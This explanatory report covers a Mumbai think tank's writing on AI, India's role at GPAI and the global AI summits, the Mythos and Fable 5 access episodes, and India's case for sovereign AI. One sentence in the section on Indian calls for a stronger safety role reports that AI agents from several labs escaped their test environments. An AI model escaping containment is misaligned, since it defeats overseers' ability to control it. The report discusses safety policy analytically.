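# Gateway House on AI governance and India's case for the Global South

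## Gateway House and what it has published on AI

Gateway House: Indian Council on Global Relations is a foreign-policy think tank in Mumbai. Its fellows write mostly about diplomacy, trade and energy, and since 2020 a few of them have also written about artificial intelligence. Ashish Bharadwaj, its Distinguished Fellow for Law and Education, published the fullest of this work in 2026. He argues that India should build its own AI instead of relying on American or Chinese systems, and offer it to other developing countries. Indian ministers talk in similar terms, and Gateway House has worked closely with the government.

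### The institution

Manjeet Kripalani and Neelam Deo founded Gateway House in 2009. Kripalani had been India bureau chief of the American magazine BusinessWeek. Deo was a diplomat who, according to Gateway House's *Executive Management* page, had served as ambassador to Denmark and Ivory Coast.

Kripalani had the idea in New York, during a 2006–07 press fellowship at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute. By Gateway House's account, she returned to Mumbai in July 2007 with a concept paper and began calling on businessmen. She chose companies with exports above 40% because she expected them to care more about foreign policy. She argued that Indian business had been leading the country's diplomacy for a decade, but that neither business nor government had taken advantage of this. Mumbai had no institute through which its companies could influence policy in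 New Delhi.

The founders decided not to take money from the Indian government or foreign agencies. Gateway House's *Founders' message*, which marks ten years of work in March 2020, describes setting up in a donor's parking lot with a small amount of individual and corporate funding. EducationWorld's *Gateway House think tank promoter*, a profile of Kripalani, names the Mahindra Group and the business leaders Mohandas Pai, Venu Srinivasan and Rakesh Jhunjhunwala as early backers. Raising the money was slow. In a 2012 Economic Times article on the trouble Indian think tanks have finding donors at home, Kripalani complained that Indian companies, even those with large operations abroad, still thought of foreign policy as purely the government's job. Members also support the institute. Gateway House's *Membership* page offers founder, corporate, associate and individual tiers, with a separate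 application form for embassies and consulates.

Gateway House refuses government money but has worked with the government. The founders write with some pride that New Delhi noticed their early research and assigned them studies on India's multilateral ambitions, but they do not mention whether it paid for the studies. The Ministry of External Affairs also co-hosted the institute's main conference, the Gateway of India Dialogue. According to Gateway House's *The Gateway of India Dialogue*, the first conference, in June 2016, drew over 220 delegates from 20 countries, along with seven senior Indian officials, four of them ministers. S. Jaishankar, then India's foreign secretary, gave the keynote.

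The programme included AI by the third Dialogue, in March 2018. According to Gateway House's *The Gateway of India Geoeconomic Dialogue*, one panel discussed AI, unmanned military systems and cybercrime, and asked what laws could cover technologies "operating outside known legal and regulatory frameworks". The Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation, supported that year's conference, as Huchel and Madan reported for the foundation in *The Gateway of India Geoeconomic Dialogue*. So foreign partners help with Gateway House's events, whatever the rule for its core budget.

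When a Gateway House fellow writes about "India's goal", the article therefore usually mixes a sympathetic description of official policy with the fellow's own hopes for it. It is still not a government document, and the reader has to separate the policy from the hopes.

AI is also a small part of what the institute does. Its website lists about twenty items on AI, while EducationWorld credits its 12 scholars and fellows with over 2,200 articles and over 100 research papers. The magazine also reports that the institute ranked 95th in the world and 26th in Asia in the University of Pennsylvania's think-tank rankings. Kripalani told the magazine that research would now concentrate on Asia and India's neighbours.

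### The terms of the debate

The Global South means the developing countries of Asia, Africa, Latin America and Oceania as a political grouping. The term is only loosely geographic, since it includes India, which is north of the equator, and excludes Australia. These countries are mostly buyers of AI. A ministry in Nairobi or Dhaka that wants a chatbot to advise farmers will usually start from a model built in the United States or China.

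Compute is the specialised chips, and the machines around them, that developers use to train and run AI models. During training, the chips repeatedly adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. After that, every question a user puts to the finished model takes a little more computing. A country that downloads a free model doesn't need compute to train it, but still needs compute to run it.

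Sovereign AI is AI that a country can build, run and regulate without depending on foreign firms or governments. In *The missing pillar of India’s sovereign AI* (2026), Bharadwaj and Sairah Zahoor, a law student, give the usual checklist: own the chips, compute, data and models, and have the talent to connect them. They add that the chipmaker Nvidia did much to popularise this list and has an obvious interest in governments believing it. But the list responds to a real worry that, as ThePrint puts it, countries like India could come to depend on systems they do not own and may not always control.

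Few countries come close to meeting the strict definition. A model that an Indian company trains in Bengaluru on imported chips is only partly sovereign, so in practice sovereignty is a matter of degree.

Sovereign AI also has a domestic history in India. AI Now Institute's *AI Nationalisms Chapter 4* (2024) treats it as an extension of *Atma Nirbhar Bharat*, or "Self-Reliant India", the doctrine of the coalition that has governed since 2014. Under that doctrine, India must depend less on other countries to achieve prosperity and national security. In AI Now's view, extending the doctrine to AI looks bold but sidesteps the question of who holds power in the industry.

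Digital public infrastructure, or DPI, means shared digital systems for identity, payments and data exchange. India's best-known examples are Aadhaar, a national identity system, and UPI, a payments system that lets a customer of one bank pay a customer of another in seconds from a phone. The systems are interoperable, meaning that many banks, companies and public offices can connect their own services to them. Princeton University's *Digital Public Infrastructure (DPI) and Artificial Intelligence (AI) in India* notes that the huge uptake of these systems has made them a model for other countries, especially in the Global South. That record is a large part of why Indian writers think the country has something to export in AI as well. But success with DPI does not guarantee success with AI, because a payments network is a set of common rules and connections, while running a large AI model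 also takes a lot of expensive hardware.

Frontier risk is severe harm that the most capable AI models could cause, such as large cyberattacks or loss of human control. The term is much narrower than "AI risk". A faked video of an actor or a biased loan decision can do real damage, but neither requires such a capable model.

Governments that worry about frontier risk tend to favor rules that limit dangerous models. Such a rule might require a company to test, before release, whether its model can break into computer networks unaided, and to hold the model back if it can. A rule that widens access might instead have the government buy chips and rent them to universities below cost, or require that any health chatbot built with public money work in a dozen Indian languages.

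The limiting rule applies to a few companies and succeeds by preventing harm, while the access rule affects many people and produces results that a minister can count. Governments with no frontier developer in their country have few companies to restrain and a lot to gain from access, so they prefer to talk about access. They are still exposed to the danger, because a cyberattack can spread beyond the country where the model was built.

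For most uses the two kinds of rule are compatible, since a model doesn't need hacking skills to give advice on crop disease. They conflict over the strongest models. If a developer publishes a model's weights (the trained numbers that make it work), anyone with the hardware can run it cheaply, and the developer can no longer withdraw it if it turns out to be dangerous. India Writes' *South by South focus on people centric solutions at India AI summit* draws much the same contrast between the earlier government AI summits, which began in 2023 and focused on frontier risk and voluntary guardrails, and the 2026 New Delhi summit, which focused on access and infrastructure.

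### The articles

Chaitanya Giri, an astrochemist who was a fellow in Gateway House's space and ocean studies programme, made the institute's first sustained argument about how India should take up AI. Giri's *Taking the artificial out of AI*, published on 12 March 2020, ties the growth of India's AI capability to how well the country can combine its indigenous philosophies with the natural sciences.

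Two research interns at the Indian Society of Artificial Intelligence and Law responded to the article within weeks. In *Position Statement on India's AI Adoption Approach*, Pandey and Ahmad (2020) warned that AI risked becoming a matter for engineers alone. They proposed that India's strategy draw on Nyaya and Vaisheshika, two classical schools of philosophy which they describe as concerned with logic and valid knowledge. Their reading may go further than Giri did.

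Giri developed the theme himself at a United Nations conference in May 2021. In *Natural intelligence is vital for AI ethics* (2021), he listed compounds of the Sanskrit word *neeti*, roughly "ethics", including *rajneeti* (statecraft), *arthneeti* (economics) and *kuneeti* (malevolent ethics). He thought English pushes people towards a choice between right and wrong, while Sanskrit makes ethics depend on the setting. He also wanted AI researchers to study the intelligence of dolphins, bird flocks and bacterial colonies before treating human intelligence as the model. His contribution is unusual and hard to apply, because somebody still has to decide which setting an AI system is in and what conduct follows from it, which Giri did not address. Later Gateway House writers kept his premise that India needs its own approach but dropped the philosophy.

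Gateway House's other listed items from those years include a December 2019 item on the economist Ajay Agrawal, who called India "the sweet spot where AI can flourish", a June 2021 profile of a company that uses cameras and AI to study factory work, and an August 2022 proposal to use AI to raise farm productivity and incomes.

ChatGPT changed the tone of Gateway House's writing on AI. On 24 August 2023 it published *India's AI Future* by Brijesh Singh, a senior police officer and adjunct fellow, which had first run in the Indian Express. Singh argued that India was less ready for generative AI than China or the United States and needed a national strategy. He wrote that India had no major investment in designing AI chips, no audited training datasets and no large model of its own, and that cloud computing was costly and too few people had doctorates. His list is gloomier than the sovereign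 AI checklist that Bharadwaj and Zahoor described three years later, but otherwise close to it. In March 2024 the government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme that funds compute, datasets and domestic models.

Rajiv Bhatia, a former ambassador, followed on 21 December 2023 with *New Delhi's quest for AI collaboration*, about the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body whose summit India had just hosted. He presented India as well placed to steer international discussion of AI because of its workforce, universities and technology. He took that list of strengths from Markham Erickson, a Google executive, who also hoped that India's rules would be compatible with those of other countries. Google has a commercial interest in compatible rules because it sells the same products in many countries.

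For the next two years AI was mostly a side topic. The later Gateway House listing has one item from 2024, an article of 29 August on what other countries could learn from Taiwan's defences against Chinese disinformation. In 2025 it has five:

- 26 June: AI is making drones more powerful, and drones are changing warfare.
- 26 June: the G7 has lost much of its influence, and the talks between India and Canada beside its summit were more useful than the summit.
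- 7 August: a leak of private ChatGPT conversations should worry India's technology firms, whose clients pay for confidentiality.
- 24 September: a section of India's new criminal code can help hold online platforms to account for spreading hatred.
- 27 November: India and Australia should work together more closely on matters that include the regulation of big technology companies.

AI became central to Gateway House's work in 2026. On 19 February, during the week of the New Delhi summit, it held a discussion with Glenn Gaffney, a former director of science and technology at the Central Intelligence Agency, and Ketan Patel, who chairs the Institute of Strategic Intelligence and Intervention. They discussed how technology concentrates wealth and geopolitical influence, according to Gateway House's *AI and great power projection* (2026).

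Bharadwaj's three articles then came out within fifteen weeks. *India’s quest for sovereign AI* (2026), published on 7 May, claims that India is moving towards technological self-reliance and could give the Global South an alternative to American and Chinese systems. The article with Zahoor, published on 9 July, claims that electricity should count as a pillar of sovereign AI. In *DPI for AI and AI for DPI* (2026), published on 19 August, Bharadwaj and another law student, Nada Shawl, claim that data from public digital systems can be used for Indian AI only under legal safeguards. Gateway House also published a short piece on 11 June about whether investors who tire of American AI shares might return to India.

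These are short commentaries, and two of the main ones first appeared in other outlets. The 2026 articles carry footnotes, mostly to government releases, consultancies and bodies such as the International Energy Agency. They base their arguments on other people's figures, as is normal for a think tank, so the accuracy of their numbers depends on those sources.

Most of Gateway House's writing on AI is about sovereignty, infrastructure and law. The harms its writers discuss are mainly everyday ones: lost jobs in Singh's article, deepfakes in Bhatia's, and misuse of personal data in Bharadwaj and Shawl's. They come closest to discussing frontier risk in a passage in Bharadwaj's May article on Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that can find unknown flaws in software without human help. Bharadwaj treats the model as a reason for India not to depend on a foreign company's goodwill,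 rather than as a reason to require tests before release.

The AI listings contain no article devoted to the summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul or Paris. Bhatia gives one paragraph to what India's minister said at Bletchley, and Bharadwaj gives the New Delhi summit a few lines. The listings are incomplete (Giri's 2020 article sits elsewhere on the site), so an article on one of the first three summits may exist. On the present evidence, though, Gateway House's writers have followed India's turns as host much more closely than the meetings where other governments set the agenda on frontier risk.

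## India's seat at GPAI and the four AI summits

India gained its first seat in an international AI body in June 2020, as one of the fifteen founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI). GPAI cannot make binding rules. Its experts study responsible uses of AI, and its members' ministers meet from time to time and issue a declaration. India later chaired GPAI's council, co-chaired one of the four AI summits and hosted another. Indian officials' requests changed little over this period. They wanted more countries to have a say and to get help obtaining AI. The agreements reached at these meetings changed more, and the one from India's 2026 summit contains very little about the dangers of AI.

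### GPAI and the merger with the OECD

India hosted GPAI's summit in December 2023 and then took over as chair of its council. The ministers' 2023 declaration listed misinformation, unemployment and threats to human rights among AI's risks. The ministers supported fairer access to computing power and datasets, and made farming a new priority for GPAI. They also promised to strengthen GPAI's "unique and independent identity" and to seek more low- and middle-income members, according to GPAI's next declaration (2024).

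Ministers adopted the next declaration in New Delhi on 3 and 4 July 2024. Their list of risks singled out "advanced AI systems" and included malicious use, disinformation, discrimination, threats to children's wellbeing, and widening digital divides, so a country's lack of access to AI counted as a risk. This is a useful idea for India because it makes access part of safety rather than a competing goal.

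The main business in July was merging GPAI with the AI work of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that India does not belong to. The merged partnership kept GPAI's name and took the OECD's AI principles as its basis. All members take part equally, whether or not they belong to the OECD, and they admit newcomers and set priorities by consensus. India therefore got a full vote, and in effect a veto, in work that the OECD had previously run without it. But GPAI lost some of the independence that ministers had promised to strengthen seven months earlier.

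The Indian government's report on the July meeting, published through GPAI, lists 44 members after the merger, which is fewer than a quarter of the UN's membership. India, which hosted the meeting, also reported that countries of the Global South appreciated its role in giving them a voice. According to GPAI (2026), the council met again in New Delhi on 20 February 2026, chaired by Singapore and South Korea, and welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia. Both are high-income countries, but the council also planned a policy toolkit to develop with countries outside the partnership. It continued its work on AI agents and on a voluntary reporting scheme for companies that build advanced AI.

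### Bletchley, Seoul and Paris

The AI summits began separately from GPAI and with a narrower purpose. In November 2023 the British government hosted other governments at Bletchley Park to discuss the risks of frontier AI. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China and India, signed the resulting declaration, as did the European Union. They agreed that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm, deliberate or accidental, and that governments should build a shared scientific understanding of the danger. India's minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, spoke more about harms already familiar to internet users. He argued that governments had let innovation in social media get ahead of regulation, which led to misinformation and abuse, and that they should not do the same with AI.

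Britain and South Korea co-chaired the Seoul summit in May 2024, which came closest of the four summits to setting limits for companies. Sixteen AI companies promised to publish how they would measure severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration. India was not among them, but it signed the ministers' statement, which committed governments to work on shared thresholds for severe risk. China attended the ministers' meeting but did not sign the statement. India's priorities at the time are clearer from the GPAI meeting it hosted six weeks later.

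India co-chaired the Paris summit in February 2025, and Prime Minister Narendra Modi gave the opening address. According to the Embassy of India in Paris (2025), he called for common standards to address risks and build trust. He said governance also meant promoting innovation and using it for the global good, and asked for access for everyone, especially the Global South. He offered to share India's experience with digital public infrastructure and announced that India would host the next summit.

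About sixty countries, including India and China, signed the Paris statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused. Vice President JD Vance had warned the summit that heavy regulation could kill the industry, while the British government wanted more practical detail on global governance and more attention to national security. The Indian embassy's account leaves out both refusals, but they mattered for the next host, which had to ask for less if it wanted the United States to sign.

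### The New Delhi Declaration of 2026

The text published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) has seven themes, each with one or two initiatives attached.

| Theme | Initiative |
| --- | --- |
| Access to AI resources | A charter on the "democratic diffusion" of AI, meant to widen access to basic AI resources |
| Growth and social good | A collection of successful AI uses for other countries to copy |
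| Security and trust | A shared store of technical tools, benchmarks and best practices, with a guidance note |
| Science | A network of research institutions that would pool their AI capabilities |
| Social empowerment | A platform for exchanging experience of AI adoption |
| Skills | Principles for retraining workers and a playbook on workforce development |
| Energy and resilience | Principles for efficient AI and a playbook on infrastructure |

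All of these are voluntary or reference material. For most of them, the participants only "take note", which in diplomatic language means acknowledging something without promising to join it or pay for it. The text sets no deadlines and requires no progress reports.

The words "risk" and "safety" do not appear in the summit declaration. Its passage on security recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. In July 2024, GPAI ministers meeting in the same city had named malicious use and the dangers of advanced systems. GPAI is a smaller group, which makes agreement easier, but the difference between the two texts is still large, given that models became far more capable in the nineteen months between them.

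Reports of the number of endorsers vary because governments kept joining. On 21 February India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, counted 86 countries and two organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) gave a figure of 89 on 23 February. IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported that Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91 by the next day. The official list has 92 entries: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The list is undated but presumably the most recent count, since it includes the three late arrivals and has one more entry than the IANS total.

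The United States, China, Russia and Britain all endorsed the declaration, which is a diplomatic success for India, but Nigeria, South Africa and Malaysia are not on the list. Their absence doesn't prove that they objected, but it is awkward for India, which hosted the summit and claims to speak for the Global South.

In separate pledges at the summit, AI companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several Indian developers agreed to publish anonymised findings on how people use AI, so that governments can see its effects on jobs and skills. They also agreed to improve testing in more languages and cultural settings. A ministry would learn a good deal from this about how AI is working in its country. Unlike the Seoul commitments, the pledges give companies no reason to hold a model back.

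Michael Kratsios, who led the American delegation, told the summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. His government still endorsed the declaration, and could do so without contradiction because the declaration is not binding.

### What a seat is worth

Gateway House's clearest judgement on meetings of this kind comes from Rajiv Bhatia's two articles on the June 2025 G7 summit in Canada, which India attended as a guest. In *G7 Summit* (2025), published before the meeting, Bhatia suggested that India use the invitation to put the case of the Global South. In *Canada, India and the G7 Summit* (2025), published afterwards, he wrote that "most multilateral and plurilateral institutions have lost their significance", including the G7, but by the end of the article he wrote that the G7 had "proved its worth". He mentions AI only briefly, noting that the leaders issued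 a joint statement on it and that Modi spoke for a human-centric approach.

Bhatia's two judgements are compatible if a forum can be useful even when it can settle little. The G7 leaders were too divided to issue their usual joint communiqué, but Modi and the Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, used the summit to start repairing relations between their countries, which was the result Bhatia valued most. On this view it makes sense for India to seek seats in bodies it thinks are weak. India is now campaigning for a Security Council seat in 2028–29, with AI as one of its priorities, according to Deccan Chronicle's *UNSC Election 2028-29* (2026).

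The argument works less well for AI than for relations with Canada, because two leaders can mend a quarrel in a private meeting, while limiting a dangerous model takes an agreement that American and Chinese developers will follow. Bhatia doubts that large forums can still produce such results. If he is right, India's seats bring it contacts, prestige and perhaps investment, but not much control over the most capable systems.

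### Access and frontier risk

The argument for moving the summits towards access starts with the governments that were absent from the first one. *Countdown to the India AI Impact Summit 2026* (Yadav, Heyes and Sarma, 2026) puts the number of states there at 28, and attendance has grown a great deal since. Governments that had no part in choosing the agenda had little reason to put a British concern with future models ahead of their own needs. Analysts in CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026) point out that India is not yet advancing the frontier of AI, so wider adoption and its consequences are more urgent there.

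Some of the harm also comes from deployment, and tests on English-speaking users can miss it. At the July 2024 meeting in New Delhi, Kalika Bali of Microsoft said that language models reflected an outsider's view of Indian culture and generative models sometimes produced stereotyped images. The New Delhi pledge on multilingual testing addresses such failures, which the Bletchley agenda mostly left out.

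Critics reply that the summits gave up a valuable focus on governance and safety to make room. Brookings' *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit* describes New Delhi as continuing a shift, already visible in Paris, "away from governance and safety toward innovation" and the promotion of national AI companies. The AI Now Institute also thinks the original vision "has diluted over time", and adds that the companies' chief executives come to the summits while ignoring other forums on AI governance. The summits are therefore one of the few places where governments could press them in person to accept limits, and a weak agenda wastes that chance.

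The declaration's wording supports the critics, though they may overstate what was lost. The Bletchley declaration was not binding, and companies could break their Seoul commitments without legal penalty. Some safety work has also continued elsewhere. GPAI still works on company reporting, and Brookings notes that safety researchers now hold more formal events around the summits, though governments make no commitments at them. Even IDSA, a sympathetic Indian institute, wanted more than the summit delivered. *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* had asked for "accountable voluntary mechanisms", but the declaration contains no way of holding anyone to account.

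A better reply is that access and frontier safety can go on the same agenda, as they did when Barbados hosted a summit on AI safety in November 2026. Participants called for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, and for shared regional pools of chips to give poorer countries a basic level of compute, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). This answers the charge that the Global South doesn't care about frontier risk. It also weakens the excuse for New Delhi, since a much smaller developing country raised both subjects. But India's main constraint was probably having to win American and Chinese signatures for its declaration, and Barbados did not have to do the same.

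Poorer countries have their own reasons to worry about frontier AI. IANS's *India warns against terrorists deploying emerging technologies* (2026) reports that Frederick Humphries of Microsoft said at the UN Security Council in November that attackers can now turn a newly found software flaw into a working attack in under 24 hours. A hospital with one part-time technician cannot patch its systems that quickly. Better AI may help that hospital, but it also needs someone to check what attackers can do with the same model.

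### Indian calls for a stronger safety role

The debate inside India shifted in September 2026, after AI agents from several leading labs escaped their test environments that summer. Chatterjee (2026) reported in *AI Is Moving From Chatbots To Agents* that the finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, had warned that AI could enable cyberattacks, fraud and manipulation. Commentators began to call for action beyond such warnings.

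In *Why India must have a plan to play with AI fire*, Ravindran and Joshi (2026) called for independent checks on AI systems, tiered rules on access and mandatory incident reporting. Ravindran chaired the committee that drafted India's AI governance guidelines, so he is partly commenting on his own work. He and Joshi think the guidelines are well designed but that India lacks the people "whose day job is to independently measure, monitor and inspect".

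Other writers wanted a dedicated body for this. Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that if India waits, others "will define what AI safety means for the developing world". The government had already announced an IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025, as a network of universities and other partners. The newspaper describes safety institutes as organisations that test models for risk and develop the science of measuring it, which requires permanent staff and access to the models. A few days after the Hindustan Times article, experts in Deccan Chronicle's *India Should Build Own AI Safety Framework, Not Copy US Pact* (2026) asked for rules suited to India, covering deepfakes and cyberattacks.

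The most ambitious proposal came from the columnist Ajay Kumar in Business Standard's *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), named after the Gandhian principle of non-violence. He argued that the EU's AI law mainly regulates how people use a system, while a frontier model can gain abilities nobody foresaw when it was deployed. He therefore suggested that India set capability thresholds, with stricter testing and oversight each time a model crosses one, much as laboratories handle more dangerous germs under stricter biosafety levels. The IndiaAI Mission would have to pay for the testing. Abroad, India would bring together countries outside the US–China rivalry to share information and verify technical claims.

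Kumar's plan depends on foreign developers wanting to sell in India. With 1.45 billion people, India could plausibly demand test results before it lets a model onto the market. But some companies might delay or withhold their best models there, and Indian diplomats have spent six years asking for more access. India would have to accept less access, at least for a time, to gain influence over safety. It has so far avoided that choice in its official statements.

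### India at the United Nations

India's recent speeches at the UN continue to prioritize access and national freedom. In September 2026 the foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, told the General Assembly that countries should be free to build AI models that suit their national priorities. He also warned that misuse of AI was worsening bias. His German counterpart, Johann Wadephul, asked the same assembly for common safety requirements for the most capable models, according to Prokerala's *India backs sovereign AI models at UN* (2026). A country could accept both positions, as long as its most capable models still had to meet the common requirements.

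At the close of the Barbados summit on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments for a global framework on AI risk within a year, with independent oversight. He proposed a framework again at the Security Council the next day. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reports that he wanted common baselines for frontier systems and common methods for verifying their risks.

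India's ambassador, Parvathaneni Harish, spoke in the same debate, but IANS's account includes no direct answer from him on the framework or the one-year deadline. Harish backed international cooperation on technology, "including through the United Nations", but with "due regard to national priorities and developmental needs". He objected to export controls that widen the technology gap and to the treatment of the Global South as "mere consumers". He also said that the risks of AI "are real", as quoted in Webindia123's *India stresses human oversight in AI use during conflicts* (2026). The danger he described was misuse by terrorists and other armed groups, and he did not propose limits on the companies that build the models.

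Harish's remarks on autonomous weapons give some hint of how India might treat the wider proposal. Guterres wants urgent negotiations on a binding treaty, but Harish preferred to keep the matter within the existing UN convention on conventional weapons, where states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule. If India takes the same approach to AI, it will probably support a framework for sharing evidence and reporting incidents, and resist one that would let an outside body decide which models a country may build.

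## The argument for self-reliance and an offer to the Global South

Ashish Bharadwaj makes the case most directly in his May 2026 article for Gateway House, *India's quest for sovereign AI*. He describes a demand in New Delhi for "digital swaraj", after the independence movement's word for self-rule. His argument has five steps:

1. Foreign companies hold capabilities that the security of India's banks and infrastructure depends on.
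2. Anthropic's Mythos model shows how dangerous this is.
3. India therefore needs AI systems under its own control.
4. Its digital public infrastructure (DPI) is an open base on which to build them.
5. The result would mix global technology with local control, and developing countries could adopt it in place of American or Chinese systems.

### What Mythos could do and who could use it

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It is a general-purpose model, though Bharadwaj calls it a "cybersecurity sentinel", and Anthropic attributes its hacking ability to its skill with code. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model found thousands of serious flaws that developers had missed, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash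 any machine running it just by connecting to it.

Anthropic considered the model too dangerous for general release and instead gave access to eleven named partners, all American, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Within ten days, the Indian payment companies One97, Razorpay and Pine Labs were asking to test their own systems with it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nervous Indian Fintechs Push Anthropic for Access to Mythos* (2026). India's finance minister called the threat "unprecedented", according to ThePrint. On 26 April CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, issued a high-severity warning about frontier models.

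Bharadwaj compares the model to a "master key" in foreign hands, which makes India's security depend on the company's goodwill. That is only partly right, because Indian banks run much of the same software as everyone else. When Anthropic reports a flaw in Linux and the maintainers fix it, Indian users get the fix too. India is more exposed where its own companies and ministries wrote the code, because an American partner has little reason to scan it. By late May, Infosys was looking for ways to patch Finacle, its widely used banking software, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mythos Risk Prompts India to Test for Financial Software Flaws* (2026).

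Anthropic will also not control access to such models for long. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project, the company predicted that many rivals would have similar models within 6 to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. If so, Anthropic's goodwill will matter less, but India will be in more danger because attackers will have them too.

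In July the IT secretary, S. Krishnan, said the government was still negotiating with Anthropic and American authorities for access to Mythos. CERT-In was practising on substitute models with an estimated 60 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). The report does not explain how officials reached that figure, and the substitutes could well lack the ability to find the most elusive flaws. CERT-In had access to Mythos by early November, nearly seven months after the launch, according to the news agency PTI in Free Press Journal's *India's Cybersecurity Agency CERT-In Gets Access To Anthropic's Claude Mythos*. Officials said they would start slowly so that the cure was not "worse than the problem".

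Mythos is an awkward example for an argument about access because its value to India comes from a frontier risk. Anthropic kept the model from Indian companies because it couldn't yet release it widely and prevent criminals from misusing it. If India built an equivalent, it would also have to decide whom to trust with it, including among the countries it hopes to supply. Bharadwaj doesn't discuss what safeguards an Indian Mythos would need.

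### The American order of June 2026

Five weeks after his article appeared, Bharadwaj had a better example than the one he had used. On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching the models off for everyone. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic believed the order concerned a way of getting round Fable's safeguards, and thought the evidence far too weak to justify a recall.

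Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Mythos 5 returned first to selected American organisations, after government approval on 26 June, according to Telangana Today's *Anthropic brings back Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US lifts export curbs* (2026).

The order confirms that a foreign decision can cut off an Indian user overnight. It also shows that Bharadwaj was worried about the wrong party. Anthropic wanted to keep serving its foreign customers, but its government stopped it, so a good relationship with the supplier would not have protected India. However, the interruption lasted less than three weeks, American customers lost the models too, and Anthropic's older models kept working.

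The order strengthened India's movement for sovereign AI. *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026) describes proposals for a $5 billion annual fund and calls to rely on open-source models. Rakshit Kumar reported in *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* that the government had begun work on a strategy for AI infrastructure under domestic control.

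### Does India need its own models?

None of this shows that India must build a rival to Mythos. The Takshashila Institution (2026), an Indian policy institute, considered the same danger and recommended that India get early access, using its "global capability centres" as leverage. India hosts over 2,100 of these centres, offices where multinationals run technology and other work, and many belong to companies that already had Mythos. Getting access this way would be much quicker than training a frontier model, but it would leave India exposed to another order like the one in June.

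Open-weight models offer some protection against losing access, since nobody can withdraw a model that an Indian agency has already downloaded. Such a model may be weaker than the best closed one, and the supplier could stop publishing new versions. CERT-In would probably benefit more in the next few years from negotiated access to the best closed model, with a good open one as a backup, than from a national model built from scratch.

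India's planned domestic models are for other purposes. KPMG's *Sovereign AI and national security* (2026), which Bharadwaj cites for India's technical plans, describes low-cost models of 20 to 50 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Models of that size could be very useful for advising farmers in Marathi, but they are unlikely to match a frontier model at finding flaws in an operating system. Bharadwaj also credits India with developing chip designs at 2 nanometres, close to the most advanced in production, although KPMG lists this only as an aim.

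Bharadwaj is unclear about how much independence he wants. He begins by demanding "absolute technological self-reliance" and ends by rejecting isolationism in favour of a hybrid. The hybrid is easier to defend. Brookings' *Is AI sovereignty possible?* (2026) also treats AI sovereignty as a matter of degree, and warns that it can become a cover for protectionism. But a hybrid needs a rule for which parts may stay foreign. KPMG leaves this question open ("Where is foreign dependence acceptable?"), and Bharadwaj does not answer it. One rule, suggested by the experience of 2026, is that India can buy a service abroad if it could survive losing it for a month.

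### Public infrastructure as the base

Bharadwaj thinks India can build such systems because of the India Stack, as India's DPI is known. He contrasts it with closed Western platforms and state-monitored Chinese ones. The contrast has some basis because, according to KPMG, public bodies govern the core systems, and the infrastructure is separate from the apps that run on it. AI services can connect to the same systems. For example, Bharat-VISTAAR, a government tool for farmers, uses a farmer's identity record, local crop practices and institutional knowledge to give advice in several languages.

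But open infrastructure is open to foreign companies too. Mishra (2026), in *India's AI summit contradictions could undermine its credibility*, points out that Google and Walmart lead on UPI. He counts this as a failure of the public approach, though UPI was also designed to let anyone build an app on a public core. India has real control over a foreign payments app because it could restrict the app without rebuilding the network underneath. It would have much less control over an AI service whose foreign supplier also owned the AI model, because the model provides most of the service's capabilities.

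### The IT Rules of February 2026

Bharadwaj's hybrid includes Indian law as well as Indian technology. He praises the amended IT Rules of February 2026 for giving platforms three hours to take down AI-generated misinformation, when they previously had 36 hours to remove unlawful content. He also welcomes the requirement that synthetic content carry metadata that investigators can use to trace its origin. The rules require visible labels as well, so that viewers can tell a video is artificial.

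The new deadline is 3 hours, down from 36, a cut of 91.7% that Bharadwaj rounds to 92%. Harm probably falls by much less, because the deadline runs from when a court or an authorised government agency tells the platform to act, and by then the video may have circulated for days. Bharadwaj concedes that such content can reach millions of people within minutes.

Some of his legal details need correcting. The three-hour limit covers all unlawful content, whether or not AI made it. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act of 2000 still protects platforms from liability for what their users post, though platforms must now do more to keep that protection, so the rules are not the "decisive break" with this principle that he describes. Parliament passed the Digital Personal Data Protection Act in 2023, not 2024 as he writes.

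He leaves out a drawback of a shorter deadline. Three hours gives a company's lawyers very little time to decide whether an order is legal, and a company that refuses a valid order could lose its protection. Most will remove the content first and contest the order later, if at all. That helps victims of fake pornographic videos, but it also helps ministers who want satirical ones taken down. A government that copied the Indian package would get both effects.

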